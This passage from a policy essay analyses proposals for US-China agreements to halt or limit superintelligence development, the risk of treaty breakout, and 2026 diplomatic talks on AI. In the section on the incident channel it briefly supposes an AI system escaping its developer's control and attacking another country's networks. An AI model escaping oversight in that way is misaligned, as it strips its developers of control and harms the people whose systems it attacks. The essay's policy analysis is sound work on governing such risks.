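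The coalition would have far less control over its two leaders. Its Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to a surprise inspection, so either could block an inspection of itself. This veto, which the Baruch Plan did not include, makes the MIRI draft easier for the two powers to sign but harder to enforce against them. A refusal would at least be a warning, and each government would keep using its own satellites, spies and informants.

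### Whether breakout is too easy

Leopold Aschenbrenner objected to arms control around superintelligence, arguing that breakout is too easy. Under the MIRI draft, both powers would keep their chips, engineers and existing models, so either could expel the inspectors and start training the same day.

The draft acknowledges the problem. If members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the draft leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. It says that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules should stop "rogue states." That answers the objection for a country that depends on imported chips, but not for the United States or China, which nobody could easily coerce.

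A better reply is that an open breakout gives the cheater only a short head start, about as long as its rival needs to resume training. Whether that head start is decisive depends on how far AI is from superintelligence when the halt begins and how fast it improves in the final stretch. An early halt, well before AI can do most AI research, gives other states more time to catch up or sabotage the cheater's project. If the halt comes late, a cheater could be so close to superintelligence that even a few months would be enough.

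This reply has become weaker since the draft came out in 2025. The draft called for a halt before anyone had trained AI that could substantially automate its own development, because a ban on training would not stop people from using such a model for research. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research, so models like it may need controls on their use as well as on the training of successors. The draft says controls on use would be more invasive.

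Katzke and Futerman instead answer the objection by arguing that governments aware of the danger would not want to break out, and that nobody could easily hide a project on this scale. They also think superintelligence would fall outside the "dead zone" where Vaynman and Volpe put AI in general, because developing it would require unusually large data centers and would not yet be part of the wider economy. That may be too optimistic, because companies already build the largest data centers for commercial products.

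### What each agreement would need

| Design | What it forbids | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Vaynman and Volpe's cartel | Military AI that breaks common standards | Being first to AGI cannot eliminate a member, and companies' commercial work hides no decisive weapon |
| Katzke and Futerman's treaty | Projects to build superintelligence | Every government able to cheat thinks a breakout would probably ruin it too |
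| Stafford and Trager's bargain | Research by the laggard toward transformative AI | The gap is the right size, and the laggard can live with losing |
| Goldstein and Salib's laboratory | Nothing explicitly, though a better secret laboratory would defeat it | Both governments can find secret projects, and the leader accepts equality |
| MIRI's halt | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Others can respond before a breakout becomes decisive, and research bans work |

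The cartel requires the least of its members because it does not restrict AGI research. The halt does restrict that research, but governments would have to give up benefits they can already see to avoid a danger they may doubt. These designs could support one another. A halt would be more attractive if members shared today's AI, and MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing for approved uses.

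### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The MIRI draft says that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to stop developing AI. It suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The talks that began in 2026 have reached this stage at most.

When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Both sides' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits." The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue," but Trump and his officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House expected a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid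 AI tensions*).

Before Trump and Xi met again, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

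Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a vaguer statement by Xi that AI should remain under human control. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

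This promise is closer to what Vaynman and Volpe's cartel covers than to a halt, and it would be very hard to verify because, from outside, a drone whose operator approves every shot looks the same as one that chooses its own targets. An incident channel is more immediately useful. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked another country's networks, a quick warning could keep that country from treating the attack as deliberate. A channel helps with misunderstandings, but a state planning a breakout would not use it.

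Meanwhile, the competition has continued. On November 16, three days before the summit, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This would close one way Chinese companies keep up. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

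Pressure for restraint has also come from the industry. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month Trump and six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding." China is not a party, so the accord gives American companies no assurance that slowing down won't help Chinese ones.

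As announced, none of these arrangements limits how powerful an AI either state may build or provides for inspections. For now, mostly economic pressures restrain the two governments. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. Washington can tighten its chip controls further, and Beijing can again restrict exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, a threat that The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* also describes. Such threats could make either government hesitate to break an ordinary promise, but not if it expected its AI to leave the other unable to carry them out.
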